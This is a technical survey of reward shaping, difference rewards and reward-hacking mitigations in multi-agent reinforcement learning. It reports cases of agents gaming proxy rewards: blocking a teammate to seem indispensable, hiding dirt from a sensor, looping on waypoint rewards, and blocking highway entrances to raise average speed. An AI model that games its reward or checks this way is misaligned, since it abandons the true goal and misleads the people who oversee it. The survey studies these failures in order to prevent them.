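Team spirit mixes individual and team rewards in fixed proportions. A difference reward instead tries to isolate what each agent contributed:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z without i).

Here z is what happened, G is the team's reward for it, and the second term is what the team would have earned without agent i.

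For example, three teammates can hold posts A, B and C. Each post is worth 1 to the team if at least one player is there. Players 1 and 2 are both at A, player 3 is at B, and nobody is at C. The table shows what player 2 earns under three kinds of reward.

| Reward for player 2 | Stays at A | Moves to C |
|---|---|---|
| Individual (the value of its post) | 1 | 1 |
| Team (G) | 2 | 3 |
| Difference (Dᵢ) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

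The individual reward gives player 2 no reason to move. The team reward G and the difference reward Dᵢ both rise by 1 if player 2 moves, but Dᵢ is less noisy because it leaves out what the teammates earn. If the other players' actions are fixed, the team's reward without player 2 stays at 2 whatever player 2 does, so any change in Dᵢ equals the change in G. Player 2 therefore can't raise one while lowering the other.

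This holds only while the other players don't move. Suppose C is worth 0.5. Players 1 and 2 could each raise their difference reward from 0 to 0.5 by moving to C alone. If both move at once, they leave A empty and the team's reward falls from 2 to 1.5.

*Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) tested difference rewards with 100 agents choosing among five sections of a beach. A section with x visitors was worth x·exp(−x/7), which is highest with seven visitors. The 20th visitor to a section lowers its value from 1.26 to 1.15. An individual reward based on the section's value still gives that visitor 1.15, while the difference reward gives −0.11. Agents with individual rewards did worst, those with the team reward did better, and those with difference rewards did best of the three.

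### Making oneself indispensable

Over a longer game, an agent can affect how well its team would do without it. Suppose a teammate is about to collect an item worth 0.2 and then hold a post worth 1. If the agent keeps out of the way, the team earns 1.2. The agent's difference reward is 0, because the team would have earned the same 1.2 without it.

The agent could instead block its teammate and hold the post itself, and the team would then earn only 1. The agent's difference reward is −0.2 for the first step, because the team would have got the item without the agent, and 1 for the second, because no teammate is now close enough to hold the post. The total is 0.8, so the agent learns to make the team depend on it.

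A program could prevent this by comparing the whole game with a whole game without the agent, which would make the difference 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. But this requires simulating one extra game per agent for every game played.

Devlin and colleagues don't give an example like this, but they also conclude that difference rewards must change the equilibria of some games. They infer this from the proof that only potential-based shaping is always safe.

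### The cost of imagining a team without the agent

Even one step at a time, the missing term can be hard to calculate. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) points out that the program needs either the complete reward function or a simulator it can reset to replay the step. It also needs a default action to replace the agent's real one, and the choice of default can affect the result. COMA, a widely used method, instead averages over the actions the agent's current policy might have chosen. It uses a neural network to estimate the team's future reward, so it needs no extra simulation. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) draws the default from the agent's past actions, which also works when actions are continuous, such as steering angles.

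Removing an agent can also put the rest of the team in a situation it has never encountered. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a team in which several agents each report on one region of a medical image and another agent combines their findings. The researchers tried rewarding each regional agent for the difference between the final report with and without its findings, but that difference partly measured how well the combining agent coped with an unusual gap in its input. They found that a simple shared reward worked well enough on its own.

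### Combining difference rewards with potentials

Devlin and colleagues combined difference rewards with potential-based shaping in two ways, called CaP and DRiP. In CaP, each agent receives the team reward plus shaping from a potential, which is what the team would earn without that agent. CaP preserves the equilibria of the original game and doesn't require the designer to invent a potential. In DRiP, agents receive difference rewards plus shaping from a potential written by the designer. DRiP preserves only the equilibria of the game with difference rewards, which may not be those of the original game.

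DRiP learned best in every main comparison. In the one-step version of the beach game, it converged 23.8 times faster than difference rewards alone. However, its potential was very informative, since it specified which section each agent should visit. A potential that encouraged slight overcrowding everywhere made the final result worse.

CaP always did better than the team reward alone. It did worse than the team reward with the designer's potential in the one-step beach game, but better when the game lasted five steps.

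The researchers also tested four agents that had to observe scattered points on a grid. On the larger of two grids, agents with difference rewards did worse than agents with individual rewards, which were easier to learn from and rarely put teammates in conflict. Adding a simple potential that encouraged agents to leave the centre improved the difference-reward agents' performance by 196 per cent, making them the best performers.

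### Hidden gifts

Credit is especially hard to assign when agents can't see how their teammates helped. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) introduces a small grid game with two agents, two doors and one key. Each agent gets 0.5 for opening its own door, and both get another 1 when both doors are open. For both doors to open, the first agent to use the key has to drop it for the other. An agent that later finds the key can't tell whether anyone left it there.

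The researchers tested nine learning algorithms, including COMA and others designed to assign credit within teams. With all nine, agents ended up opening both doors less often than agents acting at random. With four, agents stopped dropping the key altogether. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help.

Hoarding the key was not the best policy under the training reward, even with the individual reward included. Once an agent has opened its door, it loses nothing by dropping the key and may earn another reward of 1. If it drops the key too early, it may miss its own reward of 0.5. The agents apparently learned to avoid dropping the key without learning when dropping it was useful, which is a failure of credit assignment and not reward hacking. In the version published in 2026, Malenfant and Richards also report that removing either reward made success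 less common.

When agents could see their own last action, the simplest algorithm, a basic policy-gradient method, learned to open both doors far more often than chance. The more elaborate algorithms still failed with the same information. The simplest algorithm's results varied widely, and the researchers reduced this variation by correcting the learning rule to account for changes in the other agent's policy. The program can apply this correction only if it can distinguish the individual part of the reward from the collective part.

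### Dividing up the final reward

Kapoor and colleagues try to assign credit over time and between agents at once. Their method, TAR², trains a network to divide the reward for a whole game among its steps, and then to divide each step's part among the agents. Agent i receives

rᵢ,ₜ = w′ᵢ,ₜ × wₜ × R,

where R is the reward for the game, wₜ is the share for step t, and w′ᵢ,ₜ is the agent's share of that step. The shares add up to 1, and the agent receives these amounts in addition to the original reward.

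The paper argues that this is potential-based shaping and so preserves the best policy. But that guarantee requires the potential to end at zero, and here it grows during the game and ends at the agent's full share of R. An agent may therefore gain by increasing its share, which is the same incentive that drew the guard away from the base. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. If the team wins 60 per cent of its games and the agent gets a 20 per cent share, its average training reward is 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72. A policy that wins only 55 per cent of games but gives the agent a 40 per cent share earns more, at 0.55 × 1.4 = 0.77.

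The experiment doesn't show whether agents exploit this. In simulated battles between five marines and six, TAR² did better than giving the reward only at the end and than two earlier ways of dividing it, and only the game's hand-designed reward did better than TAR². But the researchers compared total rewards, which included damage and kills as well as victory, rather than win rates.

MARS-RA, the method in which a model compares robots' camera views, does set the final potential to zero. Wang and colleagues ask the model about each pair of robots twice, in both orders, because the order of the images can bias its answer. They then fit a score c to each robot so that the chance of the model preferring robot i to robot j is

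exp(cᵢ) / [exp(cᵢ) + exp(cⱼ)].

The program converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 and uses the shares as potentials. With two robots, if one score is 1 higher than the other, the shares are about 0.73 and 0.27. A robot can therefore raise its potential by lowering a teammate's score, but only temporarily.

Wang and colleagues tested MARS-RA on three simulated tasks: two robots passing through a doorway (52 per cent of attempts succeeded), three herding sheep (68 per cent) and four collecting balls (46 per cent). They report that it beat every other method on all three tasks. Learning was less stable and results were worse overall when the model scored each robot directly instead of comparing pairs. Two real robots, trained in a simulated copy of a room, then passed through the real doorway without colliding in 16 of 25 attempts.

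The two best models matched the simulator's measure of contribution in just over 70 per cent of comparisons. More accurate models produced more successful robots, and asking more questions helped the weaker models most. Errors were most common when all the robots were facing a wall.

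## Training methods that limit the pull of intermediate rewards

A designer who wants to keep a bonus that is not potential-based can change how training uses it. Several methods do this, and they differ mainly in where they get information about winning. Researchers developed most of them for a single learner, so their guarantees need to be rechecked when opponents and teammates also learn.

### Fading the bonus out

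The simplest method is to reduce the weight of the intermediate reward to zero during training. Bansal and colleagues did this in 2018 with simulated bodies that wrestled in a sumo ring and played other contact games. Each agent's reward was

αs + (1 − α)R,

where s is a reward for basic skills such as standing and walking, R is the result of the match, paid at the end, and α falls steadily from 1 to 0. For most of training, only the result counted.

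Once the weight on the intermediate reward reaches zero, the best responses and equilibria are those of the true game. But the agents may not find them in the remaining training time, because they can keep habits they learned from the intermediate reward. For example, the team that learned to hold a hill for a draw, which is worth zero, would now do better by attacking, which earns 0.2 on average. Wins and losses vary so much, though, that the team needs about 100 attacks to tell an average of 0.2 from zero. If it now attacks in one game in a thousand, that takes about 100,000 games, or more if it has forgotten how to attack well.

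When several agents learn together, a habit can also last because it has become an equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, a temporary bonus for hunting hare could leave both agents hunting hare after the bonus ends, since neither gains by switching alone. The same effect can help, since the earlier bonus of 1 for hunting stag starts both agents moving towards the better equilibrium. With the full bonus, hunting stag is worthwhile if the partner does so with a probability above one third, but this threshold rises back to two thirds as the bonus fades. The designer should therefore remove the bonus only after both agents hunt stag more than two thirds of the time. A schedule based on the agents' behaviour would do this better than one based on the number of games played.

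In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues proposed a similar schedule for single agents, called policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES). Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave PIES a harder test in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, using Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. The bonus they used, random network distillation (RND), rewards the agent for reaching screens that a second network predicts badly, usually unfamiliar ones.

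The PIES agents did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as the bonus's weight approached zero, halfway through training, and never recovered. They finished below agents that kept the full bonus throughout, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). Useful behaviour disappeared along with the bonus, which is the opposite of a habit persisting after its reward is gone. A designer therefore can't assume that either slower or faster fading is always safer. The relationship between how fast a reward adapts and how stable the learner remains is an unresolved problem, according to Bahrpeyma.

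### Letting another agent pursue the bonus

Huang and Ontañón's action guidance (2020) trains the main agent only on the sparse reward and a separate auxiliary agent on the intermediate rewards. Early in training, the auxiliary agent chooses many of the main agent's moves. Its share then shrinks until the main agent plays alone. Huang and Ontañón tested the method in μRTS, a small real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build units and fight. They reported that the main agent learned to pursue the true objective while keeping most of the learning speed that intermediate rewards provide.

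The main agent never receives the bonus, so it has no incentive to collect it repeatedly, but it still needs the auxiliary agent to produce some wins it can learn from. If the auxiliary agent circles forever because the loop is worth more than a win, the main agent gets no terminal reward and learns nothing.

The main agent also has to learn from moves it might not have chosen. If the auxiliary agent picks a move with probability 0.9 and the main agent would have picked it with probability 0.1, an exact correction gives that move a weight of one ninth. Over 50 such moves, the weights multiply to less than 10⁻⁴⁷, so practical algorithms correct only part of the difference, which leaves some bias.

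Opponents that also learn would add another complication, because they would adapt to the auxiliary agent's style of play while it was choosing the moves. The main agent would then face opponents that had adapted to a different agent.

### Making the win rate a floor

An agent can also train on the bonus and the terminal reward together, as long as this doesn't make it win less. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) introduces EIPO, a method that treats this condition as a constraint. Let J(π) be a policy's true return and B(π) its return from the bonus. EIPO looks for the policy with the highest J(π) + B(π) among those whose J(π) equals the best achievable.

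Nobody knows the best achievable return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy, π_E, on the true reward alone and uses its return as a stand-in. The mixed policy then maximizes

(1 + α)J(π) + B(π),

where α is a number that the program adjusts. If the mixed policy earns less true reward than π_E, α rises and winning counts for more. If it earns more, α falls towards zero. The program alternates between improving the two policies, using games played by one to train the other, and switches when progress stalls.

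In the hill example, holding earns a bonus of 1.0 and attacking earns a true reward of 0.2. Attacking is better under the mixed objective when 0.2(1 + α) > 1, so α must rise above 4. With a fixed weight, the designer would have to guess this threshold.

Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games with the RND bonus. The bonus helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge and hurt in James Bond, and in both games EIPO matched the better of training with and without it. They report consistent gains across the full set. If π_E is optimal for the task and the constraint holds, the mixed policy is optimal too. But when wins are so rare that π_E never learns, the constraint requires almost no task reward, and a policy that only collects the bonus can satisfy it. Sharing games between the policies helps because π_E also learns from any win by the mixed policy.

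*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) describes a later method, HEPO, whose floor is the true-task performance of a policy trained only on the designer's intermediate rewards. The main policy must do better than this floor. HEPO also has a simpler training procedure, without EIPO's switching rule. Its floor doesn't depend on an agent learning from sparse rewards, but it can be low. In the hill example, a policy trained only on the hill reward always draws, so HEPO's floor would be 0, while EIPO's would be 0.2 if π_E had discovered attacking.

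When the opponents are also learning, both policies must face the same opponents for the comparison to be valid. If π_E earned its win rate against earlier, weaker opponents, the minimum win rate it sets for the other policy will be too high, and the program will raise α even though the bonus has done no harm.

### A gap known exactly

Constraints are easiest to judge when the designer knows every way to exploit the reward. Osei (2026) built such a case for a single agent in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four pieces of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin, one piece at a time, or hide it under a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, so hiding dirt earns the same score as removing it. The true reward counts only dirt delivered to the bin.

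Osei defined a cost of 1 for each piece of dirt that the robot covers, plus 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Over a whole episode,

rise in sensor reading = pieces delivered + cost.

A delivered piece of dirt adds 1 to both the sensor reading and the true reward. A covered piece, or one that the robot picks up but never delivers, adds 1 to both the reading and the cost. Untouched dirt adds nothing to any of them. The rise in the reading therefore equals the number of deliveries plus the cost, so if the program kept the cost from exceeding K, deliveries could fall at most K short of that rise. Osei did not test this hard limit and instead subtracted twice the cost from the training reward.

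| Final policy | Deliveries (out of 4) | Pieces covered | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the sensor reading | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Trained with the penalty | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Osei describes the second policy as free of both exploits. But it covered nothing and still had a cost of 1, so by the paper's definition it must have ended the episode carrying a piece of dirt. The figures for the first policy are also slightly inconsistent. Its sensor reading rose from 20 at the start to 23 at the end, but the accounting check gives a rise of only 2.

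Besides the penalty, the second agent also had longer training, at 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. The demonstrations were probably important, because in an earlier version new experience gradually overwrote them and performance fell back towards that of the first agent.

Osei stresses that the agent never receives the true reward. But the true reward is the sensor's rise minus the cost, so, ignoring discounting and shaping, a penalty equal to the cost would restore it. The designer needs a complete list of exploits to calculate that penalty. No such list exists for a reward for holding the ball, because whether possession was useful depends on what the opponents would have done.

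### Converting an arbitrary bonus into a potential

A designer who can't list the exploits may be able to cancel the bonus afterwards. In 2024, Forbes and colleagues proposed giving the agent any bonuses during the episode and subtracting their total on the last step, adjusted for discounting, so that the discounted bonuses in each episode add up to zero. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), is a form of potential-based shaping and preserves the best policy as long as no bonus depends on actions the agent takes after receiving it. This condition excludes most rewards for empowerment, which measure what the agent could do later. A reward for swaying a vote would qualify if the program gave it after the vote.

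A more general version, generalized reward matching (GRM), can subtract each bonus sooner, for instance 1 or 10 steps after giving it. Forbes and colleagues tested both methods in a small maze where an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The bonus rewarded cells that the agent had rarely visited in that episode, so it could also reward delay. The table gives results for the largest bonus tested. "Centred" means that the program first subtracted the average bonus, so that the final deduction would not penalize the end of every episode.

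| Bonus | Average steps per episode after training | Training steps needed (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 634.8 | never learned |
| Unconverted | 62.0 | 6.07 |
| PBIM | 634.7 | never learned |
| PBIM, centred | 51.2 | 1.26 |
| GRM, 10-step delay, centred | 38.0 | 1.19 |
| GRM, 1-step delay | 35.7 | 5.86 |

Converting the bonuses removed most of the dawdling and usually made learning faster. However, PBIM worked only after centring, which the theory does not require. In a simpler task that needed no bonus, adding the unconverted RND bonus increased the time to reach good performance from about 500 episodes to about 4,000. The centred conversions avoided most of that delay.

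In the 2025 tests on Montezuma's Revenge, PBIM agents never scored a point, because the discount adjustment makes the final deduction grow exponentially with the number of steps between the bonus and the end. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 received 100 steps before the end leads to a deduction of 2.7 on the last step, and one received 1,000 steps before leads to a deduction of about 23,000. GRM with a one-step delay avoided this growth but still did significantly worse than the unconverted bonus.

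If γ is 1, as is common with language models, the deduction is the sum of the bonuses. But then learners that use the whole return after each action would gain little from the method, as with other potential-based shaping.

Forbes and colleagues responded in 2025 with ADOPS, a method that lets an agent keep some of the bonus. ADOPS estimates each action's value separately for the true reward and for the bonus, and it changes the bonus only when it would reverse a preference based on the true reward. Suppose an action is worth 0.05 less than the policy's average in true reward but 0.10 more in bonus. The action looks better than average by 0.05, so ADOPS cuts the bonus by slightly more than 0.05. If an action's true value is at least average, ADOPS may raise the bonus but never cuts it.

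A version of ADOPS that phased in these corrections during training scored significantly higher than agents with the unconverted bonus (p = 0.038). The proof requires accurate value estimates and a learner that doesn't settle on an unstable policy. Before an agent has ever won, its estimates of true reward are likely to be the same for every action. ADOPS would then have no basis for cutting any bonus, so it would give little protection when a sparse-reward agent is most likely to start farming the bonus.

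### Learning a reward from ranked play

Abboud and Gal designed ARMS for multiple agents from the start. It replaces the sparse reward with a dense one that a neural network learns. Training alternates between two phases. In one, the agents play and learn from the network's current rewards. In the other, the program samples pairs of short stretches of play and trains the network to give a higher total reward to the stretch that earned more of the original reward. All the agents share one reward network, which takes only one agent's observation and action as input.

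According to the theorem behind ARMS, if two rewards rank every possible course of play in the same order, including ties, then an agent has the same best responses under either reward when the other agents' policies are fixed. If this holds for every agent, the game has the same Nash equilibria under both rewards.

The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, meaning that the same actions always lead to the same next state, and its proof also treats the other agents' choices as deterministic. Without these assumptions, two rewards that rank outcomes the same way can produce different best responses. Suppose a loss, a draw and a win are truly worth 0, 0.4 and 1, while the learned reward gives them 0, 0.6 and 1. A gamble that wins half the time and otherwise loses is worth 0.5 under both. The gamble is truly better than a certain draw, but an agent following the learned reward chooses the draw.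 Opponents that randomize can create such gambles, and in games like rock-paper-scissors every equilibrium requires them to randomize.

In a game with only wins and losses, reward hacking from intermediate rewards disappears if the network gives every win the same total reward and every loss the same lower total. Training on short stretches of play can't ensure this, and ARMS only encourages the network to match the ranking.

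Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on agents that share a crowded 20-by-20 grid and receive a new destination whenever they reach the old one. The original reward is 0.01 for each waypoint along a suggested route. To make it sparse, they accumulated the reward and gave it to the agents every 20 steps. The table shows the total waypoint reward at the end of training, averaged over ten runs with one of the two learning algorithms.

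| Agents | No shaping | Potential from distance to goal | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| 16 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 32 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |

ARMS collected far more reward than the alternatives, but its agents rarely reached a destination. A team of 16 reached about one destination in every two episodes of 256 steps. The agents had learned to step back and forth, which earned them a waypoint reward about half the time. The waypoint reward was an intermediate reward, and a network that learns to rank play by an exploitable reward will learn to reward behavior that exploits it.

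Limited exploration made this worse. When agents kept repeating the same movements, the reward network had little else to learn from, and its rewards then reinforced those movements. After the researchers raised the exploration setting from 0.023 to 0.35, the 16-agent team reached about 8 destinations per episode, and a 32-agent team went from about 3 to 30. With the other learning algorithm, a team of 8 still reached only about one. Abboud and Gal report these figures only for ARMS, so it is unclear whether the other agents reached more destinations.

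After training with more exploration, ARMS agents also collided less on 50 unfamiliar maps. With 32 agents, the collision measure was 4.3, compared with 6.6 for potential-based shaping and 7.8 without shaping. Training on the learned reward therefore produced some real coordination.

Ranking play by wins instead of waypoints would remove this exploit from the original reward. But a 16-step stretch from the middle of a match has no result, so the program would have to compare whole matches or label each stretch with its match's result.

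### Staying close to a reference policy

Another approach penalizes the agent for leaving familiar situations, because a bonus is only reliable there. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They call a training reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy. Requiring this correlation is more practical than requiring Skalse and colleagues' unhackability, because the two rewards may disagree completely in situations that the base policy never reaches.

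Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Both gains are relative to the base policy and measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. If the base policy spends half its time in each half of the possible situations, and the new policy splits its time 90–10 but otherwise behaves the same, χ² is 0.64. With r = 0.8, the penalty term is 0.48. A proxy gain of 0.7 then guarantees a true gain of at least about 0.28, while a proxy gain below 0.48 does not guarantee any true gain.

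Language model training commonly penalizes a policy for choosing actions differently from the base policy. This penalty can miss problems that build up over time. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the base policy by this measure, but its patients' glucose levels went far outside the healthy range.

The researchers compared the penalties in several environments. In the traffic simulation, the proxy reward was average speed, and the agent trained without a penalty learned to block the entrances to a highway so that cars already on it could go faster. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

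| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with a KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy with a χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The χ² penalty prevented the collapse and always improved on the base policy. In the pandemic simulation it recovered only a small part of the possible gain, presumably because the best policy was far from the base policy. The researchers report each method at its best penalty weight, which they could find only by measuring the true reward. This is a serious problem when the true reward is hidden, but game designers can tune the weight by measuring win rates.

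Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, strengthened the method. Their agent maximizes its return under the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. The resulting bound is

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

In the example above, it guarantees a true gain of 0.33 instead of 0.28. Across the tested environments, agents trained this way had better worst-case returns than those trained with the earlier method, and their true returns remained competitive.

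Part of the improvement came from estimating χ² more accurately. The program makes this estimate with a second neural network, and Liu and colleagues found that the original method had trained this network too little. Agents trained with the original method still entered situations that the base policy never visited, where neither bound applies. Training the network longer reduced these visits. To choose r, the researchers tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, but they say that no principled method exists.

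The definition is also hard to apply to sparse-reward games because it compares rewards step by step. A bonus for holding the ball arrives mid-match and the terminal reward arrives at the end, so they never occur on the same step and their correlation is about zero or slightly negative. The designer would have to compare totals over whole matches instead, and χ² would then measure differences between whole matches, which can be enormous.

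The other difficulty is that the correlation depends on the opponents. Suppose the base policy pushes its players up the pitch in half its matches. Against the cautious team in the earlier example, pushing up raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and the bonus for it correlates at about +0.10 with the result. Against the counter-attacking team, pushing up lowers the chance by as much, and the correlation is about −0.10, even though the base policy and the bonus are the same. In self-play, an agent that pushes up more often also gives its opponents more practice at counter-attacking, so training can eliminate the correlation that justified the bonus. A designer would need to measure the correlation again whenever the opponents change.

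### Caps, gates and short horizons

Capping the total bonus per game gives a cruder guarantee. Suppose a win is worth +1, a loss −1, and the total bonus always stays between 0 and 0.1. Without discounting, the best policy in training has a true return at most 0.1 below the best possible against the same opponents, because the bonus can't make up a larger gap. Its win rate is therefore at most 5 percentage points below the best possible. The cap must apply to the whole game, since clipping individual rewards can let agents accumulate reward by repeating a loop of actions.

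A gate gives the agent a bonus only when it meets some condition, such as winning. Gating on wins stops the agent from earning bonuses in games it loses, but it also removes the bonus before the first win, when it would help most. *DIVER*, a 2025 method for training language models to reason, uses clipping and gating to keep the model from exploiting a bonus for varied answers.

MONA, published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2025, shortens the agent's horizon instead. The agent learns only from the immediate reward for each action, which includes an overseer's judgement of whether the action is likely to prove useful later. An agent trained this way would have no reason to leave a waypoint just to return and collect its reward again, because the later reward wouldn't count towards the decision to leave. But all the foresight must come from the overseer. The overseer's approval is also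 an intermediate reward, so an agent can still learn actions that merely look promising. The method is aimed at exploits that take several steps, not at one-step exploits such as sending a single misleading message in Among Us.

### What each method needs to know

| Method | What the designer must have |
|---|---|
| Fading the bonus | A way to tell when the agents can manage without it |
| Action guidance | An auxiliary agent that sometimes wins |
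| EIPO | A policy that can learn something from wins alone |
| HEPO | A bonus-trained policy good enough to serve as a floor |
| Exact cost penalty | A complete list of exploits |
| PBIM and GRM | The learner's discount factor and a bonus that doesn't depend on later actions |
| ADOPS | Good estimates of how each action affects the true return |
| ARMS | A trustworthy sparse reward that can rank stretches of play |
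| Penalties for leaving a base policy | A decent base policy and a correlation that holds against current opponents |
| Cap on the total bonus | The value of a win |
| MONA | An overseer who can judge actions in advance |

Most of these requirements become harder to meet when opponents learn, because a floor, a value estimate or a correlation can go out of date. Capping the bonuses or converting them with PBIM is less affected by this. With PBIM, the discounted bonuses in each game add up to zero whoever is playing, and with a cap of 0.1, the training return cannot exceed the true return by more than 0.1. Neither method ensures that the agents learn to win, but both limit how much a rising training reward can mislead the designer.

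## Checking whether an intermediate reward is being gamed

The easiest checks need no trained agent. The designer can list every event that earns intermediate reward, work out how a player could repeat it, and add up the rewards and penalties for one trip around each cycle. If the sum is positive, the earlier break-even calculation gives the weight above which repeating the cycle earns more than winning. The search has to include cycles that need two players, such as two teams repeatedly capturing a post from each other. The sum should leave out any potential-based term, because discounting can make such a term add up to a small positive amount around a harmless cycle.

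This check misses cycles that nobody thought of, as well as one-time bonuses that favour a losing strategy. Scripted policies can reveal some of these. Before training the cleaning robot, Osei wrote one policy that hid any dirt it stood on and another that always took dirt to the bin. Over 20 random layouts, the first averaged a sensor reading of 24.0 and a true reward of 0, while the second averaged 23.9 and 3.6, which made the flaw clear.

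*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods that use language models to write reward functions, applies the same test to an established benchmark. Scripted policies that made a simulated humanoid hop backwards or rock in place earned about as much from the benchmark's own rewards for walking and crawling as the high-scoring trained policies did.

Recorded games allow another quick test. The same paper describes a method called CARD, which accepts a new reward function only if it ranks successful attempts above failed ones. For a competitive game, the designer could calculate each team's total intermediate reward in each recorded match and count how often the losing team collected more than the winning one. But recorded games don't include strategies that no agent has discovered yet.

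### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The designer can also compare the training reward with the true reward directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced a distance for this, called EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. They argued that training an agent and watching it play can fail to reveal a bad reward. Suppose the designer prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent looks fine as long as it can reach A, but if an opponent learns to block A, the agent goes for C, the worst outcome.

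EPIC first removes any potential-based shaping by replacing each reward with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the average E is over randomly chosen states S and S′ and actions A. A potential adds γΦ(s′) to the reward for entering s′ and subtracts Φ(s′) from every reward for leaving it. The formula adds γ times the average reward for leaving s′, so the two cancel. The same happens for s, and the last term removes what is left.

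The program then calculates the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a sample of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. Rewards that differ only by a potential or a positive scale factor have a distance of 0.

A bonus can make never winning the best policy in training even when the EPIC distance between the true and training rewards is small. For example, a game might have a field, a waypoint and an end state. The agent can move between the field and the waypoint, or win immediately from either for a true reward of 1. The designer adds 0.03 for each move from the field to the waypoint. With γ = 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth 0.03/(1 − 0.99²), or about 1.51, so the best policy in training never wins. Yet if the program samples every pair of states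 equally, the EPIC distance is only 0.013.

Gleave and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much true return an agent can lose by optimizing the wrong reward. The limit is the product of the distance, 16, 1/(1 − γ), the size of the true reward and a factor for how well the sample covers the moves that good policies make. In this example 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so the limit is far above 1, the most return the agent can lose.

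EPIC also treats the game as endless, so a designer who forgets to set the final potential to zero will still get a distance of 0, even though this mistake can change the best policy.

EPIC pairs states at random, including states that no single move connects, and a learned reward can give meaningless values for such pairs. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) introduced DARD, a distance that instead uses transitions the game allows. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses cases where the designer has sampled only a few of the possible transitions.

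*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposed a family of distances between rewards with stronger guarantees. The worst-case loss, as a share of the range of possible true returns, is small if and only if the STARC distance is small. But the constant that links the two depends on the game and can be large. In 49,152 comparisons of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC.

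Estimates of STARC distance are less reliable when the program can't list every state. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a potential-shaped copy of it was about 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimates still ranked the tested rewards in the expected order, so a designer could use them to choose between candidate rewards but not to conclude that one is safe.

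When opponents learn, the rules one agent faces keep changing, so the designer would have to recalculate a STARC or DARD distance for each new set of opponents. EPIC avoids this because it doesn't use the rules, but its guarantee is looser. Skalse and colleagues leave the multi-agent case to future work.

### What to record during training

During training, the designer should log each reward term separately, along with the held-out win rate and the length of games and messages. If only the total reward is logged, a rise of 0.4 could come from winning more or from capturing more posts.

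You can also check a potential-based term by computing its discounted sum over each game, which should always be −Φ(s₀). If games from the same starting state give different sums, the program has a mistake, such as clipped rewards or a final potential that isn't zero.

The clearest warning sign is an intermediate reward that rises while the win rate stays flat or falls. Longer games can be a sign that agents are farming the reward, and longer messages can be a sign that they earn reward by talking. All of these can also have harmless causes. For example, games get longer when both sides learn to defend.

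The self-play win rate can't show whether a policy is gaming an intermediate reward, because in a symmetric game without draws it stays at one half however well the policy plays. The win rate against slightly older copies is a little more informative, but it can also mislead. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock beats its previous version every time and never improves. In a game with unequal sides, such as Among Us, the self-play win rate need not be near one half, but it still measures only the balance between the two sides.

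The held-out win rate should therefore come from a fixed panel of opponents with different styles, and the designer should look at the win rate against each one separately. In the football example, pushing up the pitch gained 10 percentage points against a cautious team and lost 10 against a counter-attacking one, so the average would show no change. If the designer uses the panel to choose reward weights or checkpoints, they should keep some opponents back for a final test.

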